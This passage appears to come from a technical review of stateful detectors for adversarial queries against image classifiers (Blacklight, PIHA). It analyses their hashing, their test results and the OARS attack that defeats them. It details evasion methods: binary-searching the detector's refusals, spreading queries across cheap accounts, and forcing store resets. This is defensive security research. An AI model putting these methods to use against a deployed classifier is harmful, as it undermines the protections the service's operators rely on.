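The rule also makes the search fast. Blacklight keeps a table that lists, for each hash, the stored queries that contain it. To check a new query, it looks up the query's 50 hashes and counts which stored query comes up most often. This takes about the same time however many queries are stored. On a desktop computer, Li and colleagues measured 4 to 8 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 query with a million queries stored. A fingerprint takes 1.6 kilobytes, so a million fit in 2 gigabytes.

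Li and colleagues used the same settings for every classifier they tested, except that they lengthened the window to 50 values for ImageNet and for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with large black backgrounds. The share of attack queries that Blacklight flagged rose quickly as the quantisation step grew from 1 (no quantisation) to 50, and then levelled off for nearly all attacks.

### How likely two fingerprints are to match

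The 2020 version by Li and colleagues contains a theorem about the chance of a match. Take two images with N hashes each, of which D differ and N − D are the same. Let S be the size of the fingerprint and T the threshold, and write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The probability Q(D) that the two fingerprints share more than T hashes then satisfies

Q(D) ≤ Σ C(N − D, k) · C(D, S − k) / C(N, S), summed over k from T + 1 to the smaller of S and N − D

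The chance of a match is at most the chance that S hashes, drawn at random from one image's N, include more than T that the other image also has. This bound holds because hash values behave like random numbers, so the 50 highest are a random sample, and because a hash can appear in both fingerprints only if both images have it.

For a CIFAR-10 image, with N = 3,053, S = 50 and T = 25, the bound falls from about 99.8% when the images share 70% of their hashes to about 44% when they share half, and below 0.1% when they share 30%. Li and colleagues measured the real probability on honest and attack queries and found it close to the bound. An upper bound limits false alarms but can't guarantee that the detector catches an attack, so they also derived a lower bound by assuming a less favourable way of picking the two fingerprints. The lower bound also falls quickly as D grows.

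The theorem takes D as given and doesn't relate it to the size of the change in the image. The rough calculation below relates the two. It is not from the Blacklight papers and assumes that values cross quantisation boundaries independently. If a share p of the values crosses a boundary, a window of 20 values keeps its hash only if none of them crosses one, which has probability (1 − p)²⁰. The salt puts each value at a random place within its step of 50, so a value that moves by d brightness levels crosses a boundary with probability about d/50.

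| Change in each value, in brightness levels | Share p that crosses | Windows that survive | Expected matches out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (the noise that NES adds) | 0.5% | 90% | 45 |
| 1 | 2% | 67% | 33 |
| 1.7 | 3.4% | 50% | 25 |
| 2.55 (the NES step between rounds) | 5.1% | 35% | 18 |
| 5 | 10% | 12% | 6 |
| 12.75 (a budget of 0.05) | 25.5% | 0.3% | 0.1 |

Most of the fingerprint survives noise as small as that of NES, but noise as large as the perturbation budget destroys nearly all of it. A change of about 1.7 levels, or 13% of the budget, brings the match between fingerprints below the threshold. With the longer window for ImageNet, 0.7 levels is enough. Two images can therefore look identical to a person and still have fingerprints that don't match.

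By the same calculation, Blacklight should flag about 98% of NES queries, and Li and colleagues measured 98.3% on CIFAR-10. The first of the 50 queries in each round usually goes unflagged, because the whole image has just moved by 2.55 levels, but the other 49 match it and are flagged.

Independence is a poor assumption when an attack changes neighbouring pixels. A late step of Square Attack alters a 3-by-3 patch of pixels (27 values) in an ImageNet picture. Even if all of them cross a boundary, at most 174 of about 150,000 windows change, so the fingerprint is almost certain to match.

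### No successful attacks in 100,000 queries

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on four tasks: MNIST, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They ran eight attacks, each starting from 1,000 images (500 for ImageNet) and targeting a random wrong label. The attacks were both versions of NES, the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, two refinements of HopSkipJump called QEBA and Policy-Driven, SurFree, and ECO, which uses scores but doesn't estimate a gradient. An attack stopped when it succeeded or reached 100,000 queries. Most attacks had a perturbation budget of 0.05.

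Blacklight flagged every attack at least once. When it refused the queries it flagged, none of the attacks succeeded on any task. It flagged at least 96.8% of each attack's queries, except for the Boundary Attack, where it flagged 95.1% on ImageNet and about 64% on the other tasks. Li and colleagues explain that the Boundary Attack closes in on the original image slowly, so its queries stay further apart for longer. Even when they let it run for a million queries, it never succeeded.

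The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, with the share of queries that the 2019 detector flagged for comparison.

| Attack | Success, no defence | Mean queries, no defence | Queries flagged, 2019 detector | Queries flagged, Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, scores | 100% | 12,621 | 1.8% | 98.3% |
| NES, labels only | 89% | 67,126 | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| Boundary Attack | 95% | 6,082 | 1.0% | 64.4% |
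| ECO | 89% | 16,887 | 1.8% | 99.4% |
| HopSkipJump | 100% | 1,205 | 1.7% | 97.1% |
| QEBA | 99% | 1,009 | 1.6% | 96.9% |
| SurFree | 100% | 1,396 | 1.9% | 96.8% |
| Policy-Driven | 100% | 1,198 | 2.1% | 97.3% |

The 2.1% for the Policy-Driven attack is slightly above the 2019 detector's ceiling of 1.96%, and Li and colleagues don't explain why. The comparison is also a little unfair to the older detector, which Chen and colleagues built to make attackers lose accounts. But it does show that when accounts were free, attackers who changed them after every ban succeeded as often against the 2019 detector as with no defence.

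Some of the zeros are weaker evidence for the defence than others, because the attack rarely succeeded even without it. On MNIST, the labels-only version of NES succeeded in 1% of undefended runs. HopSkipJump was a much harder test, since it succeeded in at least 95% of undefended runs on traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

High detection coverage, to which Li and colleagues attribute the zeros, can't fully explain them. If Blacklight flags 97.1% of HopSkipJump's queries, an attacker who sends 100,000 should still get about 2,900 answers, more than twice the 1,205 queries the attack needs on average. The Boundary Attack would get about 35,600 answers, almost six times as many as it needs. A query passes if it is unlike all the earlier ones, but these attacks depend on comparing similar queries, so presumably they fail because they can't use the answers they get. If so, an attack that could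 use answers to widely spaced queries would need only a small share of its queries to pass.

### Noise, shifts and larger steps

Li and colleagues then tested attackers who know about Blacklight and try to make their queries less alike. In the simplest test, on CIFAR-10, the attacker adds random noise to every query or slightly shifts, rotates or zooms it. This is a form of the query blinding that Chen and colleagues had used in 2019.

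Without a defence, noise with a standard deviation of 0.005, or 1.3 brightness levels, cut HopSkipJump's success rate to 5% and that of NES to 15%. The Boundary Attack still succeeded in 85% of runs at that level, but no attack succeeded at 0.05. With shifts instead of noise, NES still succeeded in every run and the Boundary Attack in 90%, while HopSkipJump and ECO failed in every run. Blacklight detected every run that would have succeeded without it.

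In these tests, "detected" means only that Blacklight flagged the run at least once, which is almost unavoidable in a long attack. If the attacker shifts a CIFAR-10 image by whole pixels, up to 10% in each direction, there are only 7 × 7 = 49 positions, so at least one must repeat within 50 queries. Li and colleagues didn't report what share of the altered queries Blacklight flagged, or how many of these attacks would have succeeded if it had refused those queries. Feng and colleagues later repeated the test with refusals and found that no attack with query blinding succeeded.

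The small number of possible edits explains much of this failure. By the rough calculation above, two copies of an image get past the detector if their brightness differs by more than about 1.7 levels. Only about 16 such copies fit between 13 levels darker and 13 levels brighter, and the attack needs a thousand or more. Adding independent noise to every pixel produces plenty of different copies, but it also hides the small differences that the attack needs to measure.

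Li and colleagues also increased the attacks' learning rate, which they say controls how much neighbouring queries differ. They raised it more than 1,000-fold for NES, until the attack never succeeded, and up to a million-fold for HopSkipJump, whose success rate fell to 15%. Blacklight still flagged every run at least once. In NES, however, the learning rate normally sets the size of the step between rounds. If they changed only that step size, the noisy copies within each round stayed as close together as before, so Blacklight was bound to flag them.

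### Guided pixel changes

An attacker who understands the fingerprint can do better than adding random noise. Pushing one value in each window across a quantisation boundary is enough to change every hash. On a CIFAR-10 image, this means changing every twentieth value, 153 in all. A change of 50 levels always crosses a boundary, whatever the salt.

This attack uses most of the distortion budget. Changing 153 values by 50 levels each moves the image by 0.044 in normalised ℓ2 distance (the root mean square change over all values), and the budget is 0.05. The attacker also needs a new pattern for each query, because each query has to differ from all the earlier ones. Only 40 patterns change one value in every twenty (20 positions and two directions), so after 40 queries the attacker has to change more values in each window.

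In the 2020 version, Li and colleagues tested this attack and stopped counting queries when the changes exceeded the budget. That happened after 23 queries if the attacker avoided any shared hash, and after 533 if the attacker allowed as many matches as the threshold permits. They concluded that the attack was impractical. But the budget applies only to the final adversarial example, so an attacker can send queries that exceed it.

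In a better test in the 2022 version, Li and colleagues gave the attacker the step size and the window length and let each attack run for 100,000 queries. The queries got past Blacklight, but no attack succeeded at any budget. Evading detection required such large changes to the image that the classifier's answers no longer gave useful information about the boundary near the original, so the search moved at random.

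The Blacklight paper also tested an attacker who has to discover the defence's settings. This attacker sends pairs of slightly different images, notes whether Blacklight refuses the second one, and finds the quantisation step and then the window length by binary search. Without the salt in the quantisation step, the attacker can work out where the boundaries lie and make much smaller changes. HopSkipJump then succeeded on 25% of CIFAR-10 images and 20% of ImageNet images, and the Boundary Attack on 20% and 5%. With the salt, the attacker could not find the boundaries and had to change 5, 10 or 15 values in every 20. No attack succeeded, and Blacklight flagged 78% of the queries.

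The 25% success rate was the highest of any attack against Blacklight in these tests within the normal budget, excluding attacks that wait for the store to empty. The attacker achieved it by learning from refusals. The salt hides the position of the boundaries, but the attacker can still infer from a refusal that two images were too close.

### Waiting for the store to empty

Li and colleagues assumed that the operator empties the store regularly, for example once a day, and tested an attacker who stops at each refusal and resumes after the next reset. This attacker always succeeds eventually, but even the fastest attack on CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump, needed an average of 1,092 resets, or about three years at one reset a day. The Boundary Attack needed 2,285 resets, NES with scores 11,471, ECO 16,590, and NES with labels only 65,837, which is about 180 years.

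HopSkipJump sent only 1,121 queries in those three years, so it got roughly one answer a day. After each reset, the first query enters the empty store and the next one collides with it. The test left the attack otherwise unchanged, and an attacker who picked queries that don't collide with each other could get several answers a day. The attacker could also work on many pictures at once, since the queries for one picture don't collide with those for another, and so produce a large batch of adversarial examples in three years.

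The estimate also depends on the operator resetting the store on a fixed schedule. If the operator instead emptied it whenever it held a million queries, the attacker could force a reset by sending a million random images. At Chen and colleagues' price of 1.50 dollars per thousand queries, 1,092 resets would cost about 1.6 million dollars. A busy service needs a lot of storage to go a full day between resets. Li and colleagues mention that Facebook's moderation systems handled about 300 million images a day, and the fingerprints for one day would take up 480 gigabytes.

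### Larger budgets and shorter attacks

With a larger perturbation budget, an attack can finish before its queries become very similar. Li and colleagues raised the budget on CIFAR-10 in steps from 0.05 to 0.2, with 20 runs per setting. Blacklight detected every run of NES and ECO at every budget. It also detected every run of HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack at 0.1, but at 0.15 it detected 55% of HopSkipJump runs and 75% of Boundary Attack runs, and at 0.2 it detected 40% of each.

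Lowering the matching threshold from 25 to 15 raised the detection rate for the Boundary Attack to 95% at a budget of 0.2, but it caused more false alarms and didn't help against HopSkipJump at that budget. These budgets are very large. *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Networks in the Wild* (Li, 2023), a doctoral dissertation that includes the Blacklight work, shows that at 0.2 an attacker can succeed just by blending two ordinary images. A person would notice many of these changes, so the missed attacks matter mainly where nobody looks at the images.

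An attacker might also try to use fewer queries. Li and colleagues combined NES with a substitute model, which cut the average attack on CIFAR-10 to 1,473 queries, but Blacklight flagged 99.1% of them. They also simulated attacks with far fewer queries than any existing attack needed, by keeping only evenly spaced queries from real attacks. When they kept 50 queries, Blacklight still flagged every run of four attacks and 89% of Boundary Attack runs. When they kept 10, it flagged 48% of Boundary Attack runs, 31% of labels-only NES runs, and at least 91% of runs for each of the other three attacks.

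Finally, the Blacklight paper tests a hypothetical attacker who learns the exact gradient from each query. Using PGD, a standard gradient method, this attacker needs about three queries per image, and Blacklight detected 81% of the runs. The result is hard to interpret because no real attack learns that much from one query, and the simulated attacker doesn't try to make its queries less similar.

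### Attacks that the tests left out

Li and colleagues ran their adaptive tests with only five of the eight attacks because they considered the eight similar. This reasoning is reasonable for QEBA and Policy-Driven, which build on HopSkipJump. It is less convincing for SurFree, which doesn't estimate a gradient and tries large angles before small ones, so its queries may be easier to spread out.

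Their image edits also left out Chen and colleagues' auto-encoder, the most effective blinding of 2019. The tests omitted the same group's method of estimating a score from two distant images, which would suit an attack on a detector that answers only widely spaced queries.

The most important attacker missing from the Blacklight tests was one who uses refusals to adjust the search itself. The binary search described above looked for Blacklight's internal settings, and the salt defeated it. But an attacker doesn't need those settings, only how much noise, or how large a step, makes a query pass. Sending pairs of images with more and more noise between them would reveal that. The attacker could then run NES or HopSkipJump with the smallest spacing that Blacklight accepts. In the noise tests, Li and colleagues instead chose a few noise levels in advance and added the noise to the attack's own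 queries, which only made the answers less accurate.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that Blacklight can't detect transfer attacks. Like Chen and colleagues, they suggest adding ensemble adversarial training, and their combined system on CIFAR-10 stopped the one transfer attack they tried. They also concede that Blacklight is "not future-proof", because an attack that didn't produce highly similar queries would evade it.

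### PIHA

*PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) kept Blacklight's shared store and its refusals but went back to a perceptual hash. As Feng and colleagues describe it, PIHA smooths the image with a low-pass filter, converts it from red, green and blue to a system that separates brightness from colour, then divides it into blocks and computes a hash from each block's local binary patterns.

A local binary pattern records how a pixel compares with its eight neighbours. Suppose a pixel has brightness 100 and its neighbours, read clockwise, have 98, 103, 110, 107, 99, 95, 96 and 101. Writing 1 for each neighbour that is at least as bright and 0 for the others gives 01110001. PIHA counts the positions in which a new hash differs from each stored hash (the Hamming distance) and refuses the query if the nearest stored hash is too close.

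This design should resist some changes that defeat Blacklight's fingerprint. If an attacker makes the whole image 13 levels brighter, nearly all of Blacklight's windows change, but every pixel keeps its order relative to its neighbours, so the pattern above stays the same. Smoothing also weakens random noise. Averaging nine neighbouring pixels, for example, reduces independent noise to a third of its size. The design is weakest in evenly coloured areas such as a clear sky, where neighbouring pixels are almost equal and a little noise can reverse the comparison.

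Feng and colleagues report that PIHA, like Blacklight, had been remarkably successful against the leading query-based attacks, and that Choi and colleagues claimed PIHA also defeats query blinding. That claim covers edits that an attacker chooses without feedback. But with PIHA, as with Blacklight, an attacker can see when a query is refused, and so can measure how far apart two queries must be to avoid refusal without knowing anything about the hash.

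## 2023: attacks that learn from the detector's refusals

Li and colleagues let attackers persist against Blacklight for 100,000 queries each, and none succeeded. In March 2023, nine months after Li and colleagues last revised their paper, Feng, Hooda and colleagues released the first version of theirs, *Investigating Stateful Defenses Against Black-Box Adversarial Examples*, which reported that NES defeats Blacklight if the attacker changes one of NES's parameters. The final version, *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, came out later that year with a more general method, Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS).

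### A wider spread of noise

The parameter is σ, the size of the noise that NES adds when it samples around an image. The original NES attack used 0.001, and Blacklight's tests kept that value. Feng and colleagues tried larger values against Blacklight in its default settings, on 500 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images. Their attack used the classifier's scores, counted any wrong label as a success, and had a perturbation budget of 0.05. It used 64 noise directions to estimate each gradient and ran for at most 200 rounds, or about 13,000 queries.

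The table shows how many images the classifier still labelled correctly, and what share of the queries Blacklight refused during the attacks that succeeded.

| Noise σ | In brightness levels | CIFAR-10, still correct | CIFAR-10, refused | ImageNet, still correct | ImageNet, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 91.7% | – | 78.3% | – |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 82.2% | 95.6% | 73.0% | 95.6% |
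| 0.005 | 1.3 | 70.4% | 89.4% | 23.0% | 0.8% |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 6.4% | 2.4% | 28.0% | 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 12.8 | 6.8% | 0.6% | 50.0% | 0.9% |

The paper's main result is that making the noise ten times larger lowers CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack from 82.2% to 6.4%, which is worse than guessing among ten classes. Of the images the classifier originally labelled correctly, the attack fooled it on about 10% with the old noise and about 93% with the larger noise. Successful attacks averaged about 300 queries, or fewer than five rounds of 64. With steps of 0.01, five rounds are enough to use up the whole perturbation budget.

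At σ = 0.005, Blacklight still refuses most queries on CIFAR-10 but hardly any on ImageNet. This fits the earlier rough calculation for Blacklight's fingerprint, which predicts that two noisy copies of an image stop matching at a σ of about 0.006 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0024 on ImageNet. The fingerprint is more fragile on ImageNet because the window is longer.

Chen and colleagues had already widened the same noise in 2019 to attack their own detector. When Li and colleagues raised NES's learning rate, they probably changed only the step between rounds.

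The attacker can widen the noise only so far. With σ at 0.05, Blacklight refuses almost nothing on ImageNet, but the attack still fails on half of the images. Over such distances the classifier's scores are no longer linear, so the estimated gradient points in a poor direction. The March paper offers a theorem that the estimate's length is very likely to be close to the true gradient's length, with a guarantee that weakens as σ grows. The theorem can't be right as stated. It multiplies the gradient by random vectors of size σ, and with 64 of them and σ at 0.001, the result has about √64 × 0.001 = 0.008 times the gradient's length, even though the guarantee should be strongest when σ is small. The ImageNet results are better evidence that wide noise weakens the attack.

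### Finding the distance by binary search

An attacker who doesn't know the detector can't know in advance which σ will pass, and the operator can change the settings at any time. The March paper therefore adds *NESRadial*, an attack that first finds the smallest noise the detector will accept. It runs a ten-step binary search over σ from 0.001 to 0.5, sending 20 noisy copies of the image at each midpoint. If the detector refuses at least a tenth of them, the noise is too small and the search continues in the upper half of the range; otherwise it continues in the lower half.

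Suppose the detector refuses copies whenever σ is below 0.006. The first trial, at 0.25, passes, and so do the next five, at 0.126, 0.063, 0.032, 0.017 and 0.0088. The detector refuses the copies at 0.0049, so the search goes back up to 0.0068, which passes, then down to 0.0059, which fails, and ends at 0.0064. The attacker has used 200 queries and knows the passing distance to within 0.0005.

This procedure doesn't depend on how the detector measures similarity, so Blacklight's secret salt doesn't help. To hide whether a copy passed, the operator would have to give up refusals as a way to stop the attack.

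The moves between rounds can also collide with earlier queries. According to the paper's text, NESRadial doubles the step after several refusals in a row and halves it when the refusals stop. The printed pseudocode has the two the wrong way round, which would shorten the step when queries are already too close to earlier ones.

Feng and colleagues made a similar change to the Boundary Attack, which uses only the classifier's labels. That attack lengthens its sideways step when many of its trial images keep the wrong label. Their version, *BoundaryRadial*, counts refused queries as keeping the wrong label, so refusals push it towards longer steps without a separate search. The second half of each round moves towards the original image. If the detector refuses every query in that half, the attack skips it and continues from the best image found in the first half.

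### OARS

The final version generalizes these two attacks into a method for any attack of this kind. Rejection sampling is a standard statistical method for drawing from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. It draws from an easier distribution and discards the draws that don't qualify. In OARS, the attacker draws candidate queries and the detector rejects those that are too close to earlier ones. The detector is also the "oracle" in the name, because the attacker learns from its response to each query whether that query was too close.

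For NES, the method runs as follows:

1. The attacker finds the smallest spread of noise that passes, by binary search.
2. The attacker sends noisy copies of the current image at that spread. If the detector refuses one, the attacker discards that noise direction and draws another, until there are enough answers for a gradient.
3. The attacker computes the gradient from the answered queries alone and moves the image along it. The length of this step is also adjustable, so that the moved image passes as well.
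4. The attacker starts the next round from the new image.

In the two-pixel example used earlier to explain NES, σ was 0.001, the two pairs of queries gave differences in probability of 0.004 and 0.008, and the estimated gradient was (3, −1). If σ is raised to 0.0064 and the classifier is linear over that distance, the differences grow to 0.0256 and 0.0512. The formula divides by the larger σ, so the estimate is still (3, −1). The attacker loses accuracy only to the extent that the classifier is nonlinear between the nearer and the farther points.

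Attacks that have to locate the decision boundary have less freedom. The queries in HopSkipJump's binary search get closer together until one collides. The attacker can stop there and accept a boundary point that is off by about the smallest gap the detector allows. This error does little harm if it is small compared with the perturbation budget. If it is larger, most of HopSkipJump's noisy copies of the point get the same label, so the attacker learns little about the gradient.

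### Why query blinding wanders

Query blinding also makes queries differ more, but when Feng and colleagues tried it against detectors that refuse queries, no blinded attack succeeded. Both methods distort the image, but they differ in what the attacker can do with the distortion afterwards.

In the example above, one pair of queries returned probabilities of 0.102 and 0.098, and the attacker wants to measure the difference of 0.004. Suppose the attacker blinds each query with its own random edit, such as a change of brightness, that typically moves the probability up or down by 0.05. The measured difference then has an error of about 0.07, some 18 times the true difference. The attacker would have to average about 300 repeated measurements to bring the error down to the size of the true difference. Without that averaging, the gradient estimate is mostly noise, and the attack moves in more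 or less random directions. Using the same edit for both images would cancel most of the error, but the images would remain as close together as before, so the detector would refuse the second one.

OARS uses the same noise to get a query past the detector and to measure the gradient. The attacker knows the noise's exact direction and size, and the gradient formula accounts for both. Widening the noise also makes the signal larger.

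### How much comes from tuning and how much from redrawing

OARS combines tuning with redrawing, but for NES nearly all of the benefit comes from tuning. In the March results, the plain attack with σ at 0.01 redraws nothing and still fools Blacklight on about 93% of the CIFAR-10 images it could fool. Blacklight refused only 2.4% of the attack's queries, so redrawing could have added very little.

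Redrawing without tuning would hardly help against Blacklight. At the original noise, about 45 of the 50 hashes in a fingerprint should match an earlier copy, so almost no draw would pass. By the same rough calculation, about one draw in 50 passes against a single stored copy when the pixel values differ by 1 level, about half pass at 1.7 levels, and almost all pass at 2.55. Redrawing therefore matters only in a narrow range of noise, where the attacker can use slightly less noise than would always pass and get a better gradient in exchange for extra queries. This range moves upwards as the attack goes on, because each new copy has to pass against all the earlier ones.

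Attacks whose queries naturally vary more should gain more from redrawing rejected queries alone. Li and colleagues found that Blacklight flagged only about two thirds of the Boundary Attack's queries on CIFAR-10, so an attacker who tries again will often get an answer on the second or third attempt.

### Results on six attacks

Feng and colleagues added OARS to six attacks: NES, Square Attack, the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, QEBA and SurFree. They tested these on five combinations of data set and detector, with 100 inputs for each and a limit of 100,000 queries, the same limit as in the Blacklight paper. Against Blacklight, the success rate of NES rose from 0% to 99% on CIFAR-10 and reached 100% on ImageNet. Two of the attacks that use only labels did much worse on ImageNet, where HopSkipJump succeeded on 50% of images and the Boundary Attack on 38%.

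The 0% comes from unmodified attacks that gave up at their first collision, whereas a real attacker would carry on. This makes little difference for NES, since Li and colleagues also found no successes among persistent attackers, and about 10% succeeded in the March test, in the easier case where any wrong label counts. The rise is very large whether it starts from 0% or 10%.

The weaker ImageNet results are consistent with how label-only attacks work. These attacks move along the decision boundary toward the original image and must resolve smaller differences as they get closer, but the detector's minimum distance between queries stays the same. HopSkipJump's theoretical error bound also grows with the number of pixel values, and an ImageNet picture has 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture. Even so, a 38% success rate means that Blacklight gives far less protection than it had seemed to.

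Two other groups have repeated the attacks, each while testing its own detector. *AdvQDet* (2024) reports that all six OARS attacks got past both Blacklight and PIHA, with success rates from 37% to 100%, compared with at least 99% without a defence. This agrees with the 2023 results. The paper also claims that its own detector reduces the success rate of OARS to 0%, so its implementation of the attacks was at least good enough to show a difference between the detectors.

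*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* reports the second retest, which had quite different results. It tested OARS with HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack against Blacklight's default settings, on 20 images per data set and with a limit of 50,000 queries. Neither attack succeeded on any CIFAR-10 image. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump succeeded on 35% of images and the Boundary Attack on 55%.

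With only 20 images, the ImageNet figures are uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, so they are compatible with those of 2023. The 0% success rates on CIFAR-10 are harder to reconcile with the other two papers. Even with a true success rate of 14%, all 20 attempts would fail only about 5% of the time.

Slow attacks are probably part of the explanation. The 2026 paper states that its HopSkipJump needed 20,000 to 24,000 queries with no defence, but doesn't say on which data set. In the 2020 version of the Blacklight paper, the median was 957 on CIFAR-10 and 12,625 on ImageNet. A limit of 50,000 queries leaves an attack as slow as the 2026 paper's little room for the extra queries a defence may force it to make.

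The noise may also have been wider than necessary, and extra noise makes the answers less useful. For the Boundary Attack, the 2026 search settled on a standard deviation of 4.0 on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet, apparently in brightness levels. Feng and colleagues had found that 2.6 and 1.3 levels were enough for NES to pass. The retest is therefore weak evidence that Blacklight resists OARS on CIFAR-10, but it shows that the attack depends on careful tuning, so results will vary between attackers.

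### Accounts and cost

The 2019 detector keeps a separate store for each account, so an attacker who knows this can divide the queries among several accounts. To find out whether a service keeps separate stores, the attacker triggers a collision from one account and then repeats the query from another. If the second account is also refused on its first query, the store is shared. If it gets a normal answer, the stores are probably separate. Against the 2019 detector, the test takes more than one image because that detector can't flag a query until it has 50 earlier ones to average over.

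In the final version, Feng and colleagues needed between 2 and 21 accounts to defeat the 2019 detector. Chen and colleagues had counted 97 detections for their best attack and thousands for plain NES. The University of Cambridge reports a price of 26 cents for an American phone verification, so 21 accounts would cost about $5.50.

The comparison is not quite fair to Chen and colleagues. They claimed security only for services that return just a label, and their attacker had to produce a particular wrong label. The March attack used probabilities and could accept any wrong label, so it needed far fewer queries. With σ at the old value of 0.001, it took about 200 queries on average against the 2019 detector, which flagged 1.6% of them, resulting in about 3 bans. With σ at 0.05, it took 1,200 queries, with 1.7% of them flagged, resulting in about 20 bans.

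The design allows at most one detection per 51 queries, and both rates are close to that limit. The detector was therefore reacting almost as often as it could, and the attacks succeeded because they ended quickly. Widening the noise raised the success rate, with accuracy falling from 15.6% at the smallest σ to 6.6% at 0.01, but it barely reduced the number of accounts needed.

Evading the detectors is also cheap. The final version puts the added cost at about 1 to 18 dollars per attack, while Chen and colleagues had estimated about 1,500 dollars for an attacker with a single account. At Chen and colleagues' price per query, 18 dollars would pay for 12,000 extra queries.

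### Other settings for Blacklight

OARS continued to work when Feng and colleagues tried other quantisation steps and window lengths for Blacklight, which an operator could change in response to the attack. The results were somewhat unstable, since OARS with QEBA succeeded on 86% of images against the default settings in this experiment but 98% in the main one. That gap is larger than chance usually produces with 100 images, so small differences between the settings in this test are weak evidence that one setting resists OARS better than another.

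A rough calculation suggests why changing the fingerprint's settings can't stop the attack. With a window of w values and a quantisation step of q, half of the windows stay the same after quantisation when each value changes by about q × (1 − 2^(−1/w)) levels. The default step of 50 and window of 20 give 1.7 levels. Doubling the step to 100 raises this to 3.4, but the attacker can find the new limit by binary search just as easily.

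Evasion would be hard only if the passing distance approached the perturbation budget of 12.75 levels. With a window of 20, that would take a step of about 370, more than the whole brightness scale. A step of 100 and a window of 5 would bring the distance close enough, but each value could then take only 3 levels, leaving only 3⁵ = 243 different windows. Nearly every photograph contains most of those, so honest users' pictures would match one another all the time.

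Coarser quantisation has some effect. The detector in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* uses a step of 80, among other changes, and forces OARS to use about twice as much noise as it needs against Blacklight. The detector relies on a second stage to clear honest users whom the first stage flags. A stricter matching threshold has a similar effect and also causes more false alarms.

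### Other ways of measuring similarity

The March paper tests whether a better hash would help. It replaces Blacklight's fingerprint but keeps the shared store and the refusals. Three of the replacements are perceptual hashes. PHash uses an image's low frequencies, AHash uses its average brightness, and WaveletHash uses a wavelet transform.

The fourth, like the similarity encoder of 2019, comes from a neural network. Feng and colleagues trained new encoders for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with SimCLR, a method that teaches a network to give altered copies of one image similar encodings. They then converted each encoding into a short code that records which side of each of a set of random planes it falls on. Two nearby encodings fall on the same side of most planes, so their codes agree in most positions, and the operator can search for similar codes quickly.

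The table gives the share of images that the classifier still labelled correctly. All the detectors used the stricter threshold. The Radial attacks ran only on images on which the plain attack had failed, so their columns give the share still labelled correctly after both attacks.

| Data and hash | No attack | NES | then NESRadial | Boundary Attack | then BoundaryRadial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
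| CIFAR-10, Blacklight's own | 91.6% | 66.2% | 10.0% | 91.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, neural | 91.7% | 56.8% | 11% | 23.8% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-10, PHash | 91.7% | – | 5.6% | – | 14.2% |
| CIFAR-10, AHash | 91.7% | – | 5.4% | – | 14.2% |
| CIFAR-10, WaveletHash | 91.7% | – | 4.4% | – | 14.8% |
| ImageNet, Blacklight's own | 78.1% | 31.0% | 8% | 76.0% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet, neural | 77.7% | 67.0% | 44% | 62.0% | 55.0% |

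Feng and colleagues conclude that the perceptual hashes do worse than the other two. That is true against NESRadial, but against BoundaryRadial they keep about 14% of images safe, while Blacklight's fingerprint keeps none safe. The difference hardly matters to an operator, because an attacker will pick whichever attack works better, and on CIFAR-10 every hash in the table keeps 11% of images or fewer safe against one of the two attacks. The final version of the paper adds PDQ, a perceptual hash that Facebook published for finding copies of known images, and OARS got past it too.

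The neural hash on ImageNet was the only countermeasure that held up to some extent. NESRadial fooled the classifier on about 43% of the images it had labelled correctly, and BoundaryRadial on about 29%. The hash's encoder, trained to ignore small alterations, evidently recognises noisy copies of a large photograph that are too different for Blacklight's fingerprint to match. The same kind of hash did badly on CIFAR-10, where even the unmodified Boundary Attack reduced accuracy to 23.8%. The ImageNet test used 100 images and the first attacks of their kind, so its results are more useful as a lead for later detectors than as a measure of safety.

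### False answers and combined detectors

Returning a random label for each flagged query, which Feng and colleagues considered, does little to hide the refusals that the attack depends on. Suppose a classifier has ten classes and the attacker sends 20 slightly noisy copies of a photograph whose label is known. True answers will nearly always repeat that label, but random ones will repeat it only one time in ten. The attacker can therefore run the binary search by counting correct labels, since there will be about 20 if the noise is wide enough to avoid detection and about 2 if it isn't.

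After the search, the attacker works at a distance where few queries collide. The occasional random answer adds a little error to the gradient estimate, but averaging over many directions removes most of it. An honest user who triggers the detector gets a wrong label without warning, which is arguably worse than a refusal.

The last defense combines two detectors, Blacklight and PIHA, and refuses any query that either one flags. The two react to different things, so an image edit that defeats one may not defeat the other. Feng and colleagues tested this ensemble, and it did not stop OARS either. The attacker doesn't need to know that there are two detectors, because refusals from both look alike and the binary search settles on the smallest noise that gets past both. The ensemble is therefore about as hard to evade with noise as its more sensitive member, but honest users are subject to the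 false alarms of both.

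## False alarms and other costs to ordinary users

An operator could respond to OARS by making the detector stricter, so that it also refuses less similar queries. The attacker would then need wider noise, and beyond some width the classifier's answers are no longer useful. But honest users also send images that resemble one another or happen to resemble a stored query, and a stricter detector refuses more of those too.

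### An upper bound on detection

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues tried to calculate what detection rate an operator can achieve at a given false positive rate. The same six researchers developed OARS.

It begins with a toy detector that rounds every value of an image to the nearest whole number. The detector flags a query only if all the rounded values equal those of an earlier query. Each natural image lies near its own point with whole-number coordinates, at a random (Gaussian) offset from it. Hooda and colleagues call this a kind of best case for the defence, because natural images are then well spread out. A natural image counts as a false positive if it strays so far from its point that it rounds to another one. The attacker adds Gaussian noise to an image, as NES does. The bound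 is

R ≤ 1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β))ᵈ · (1 − F)

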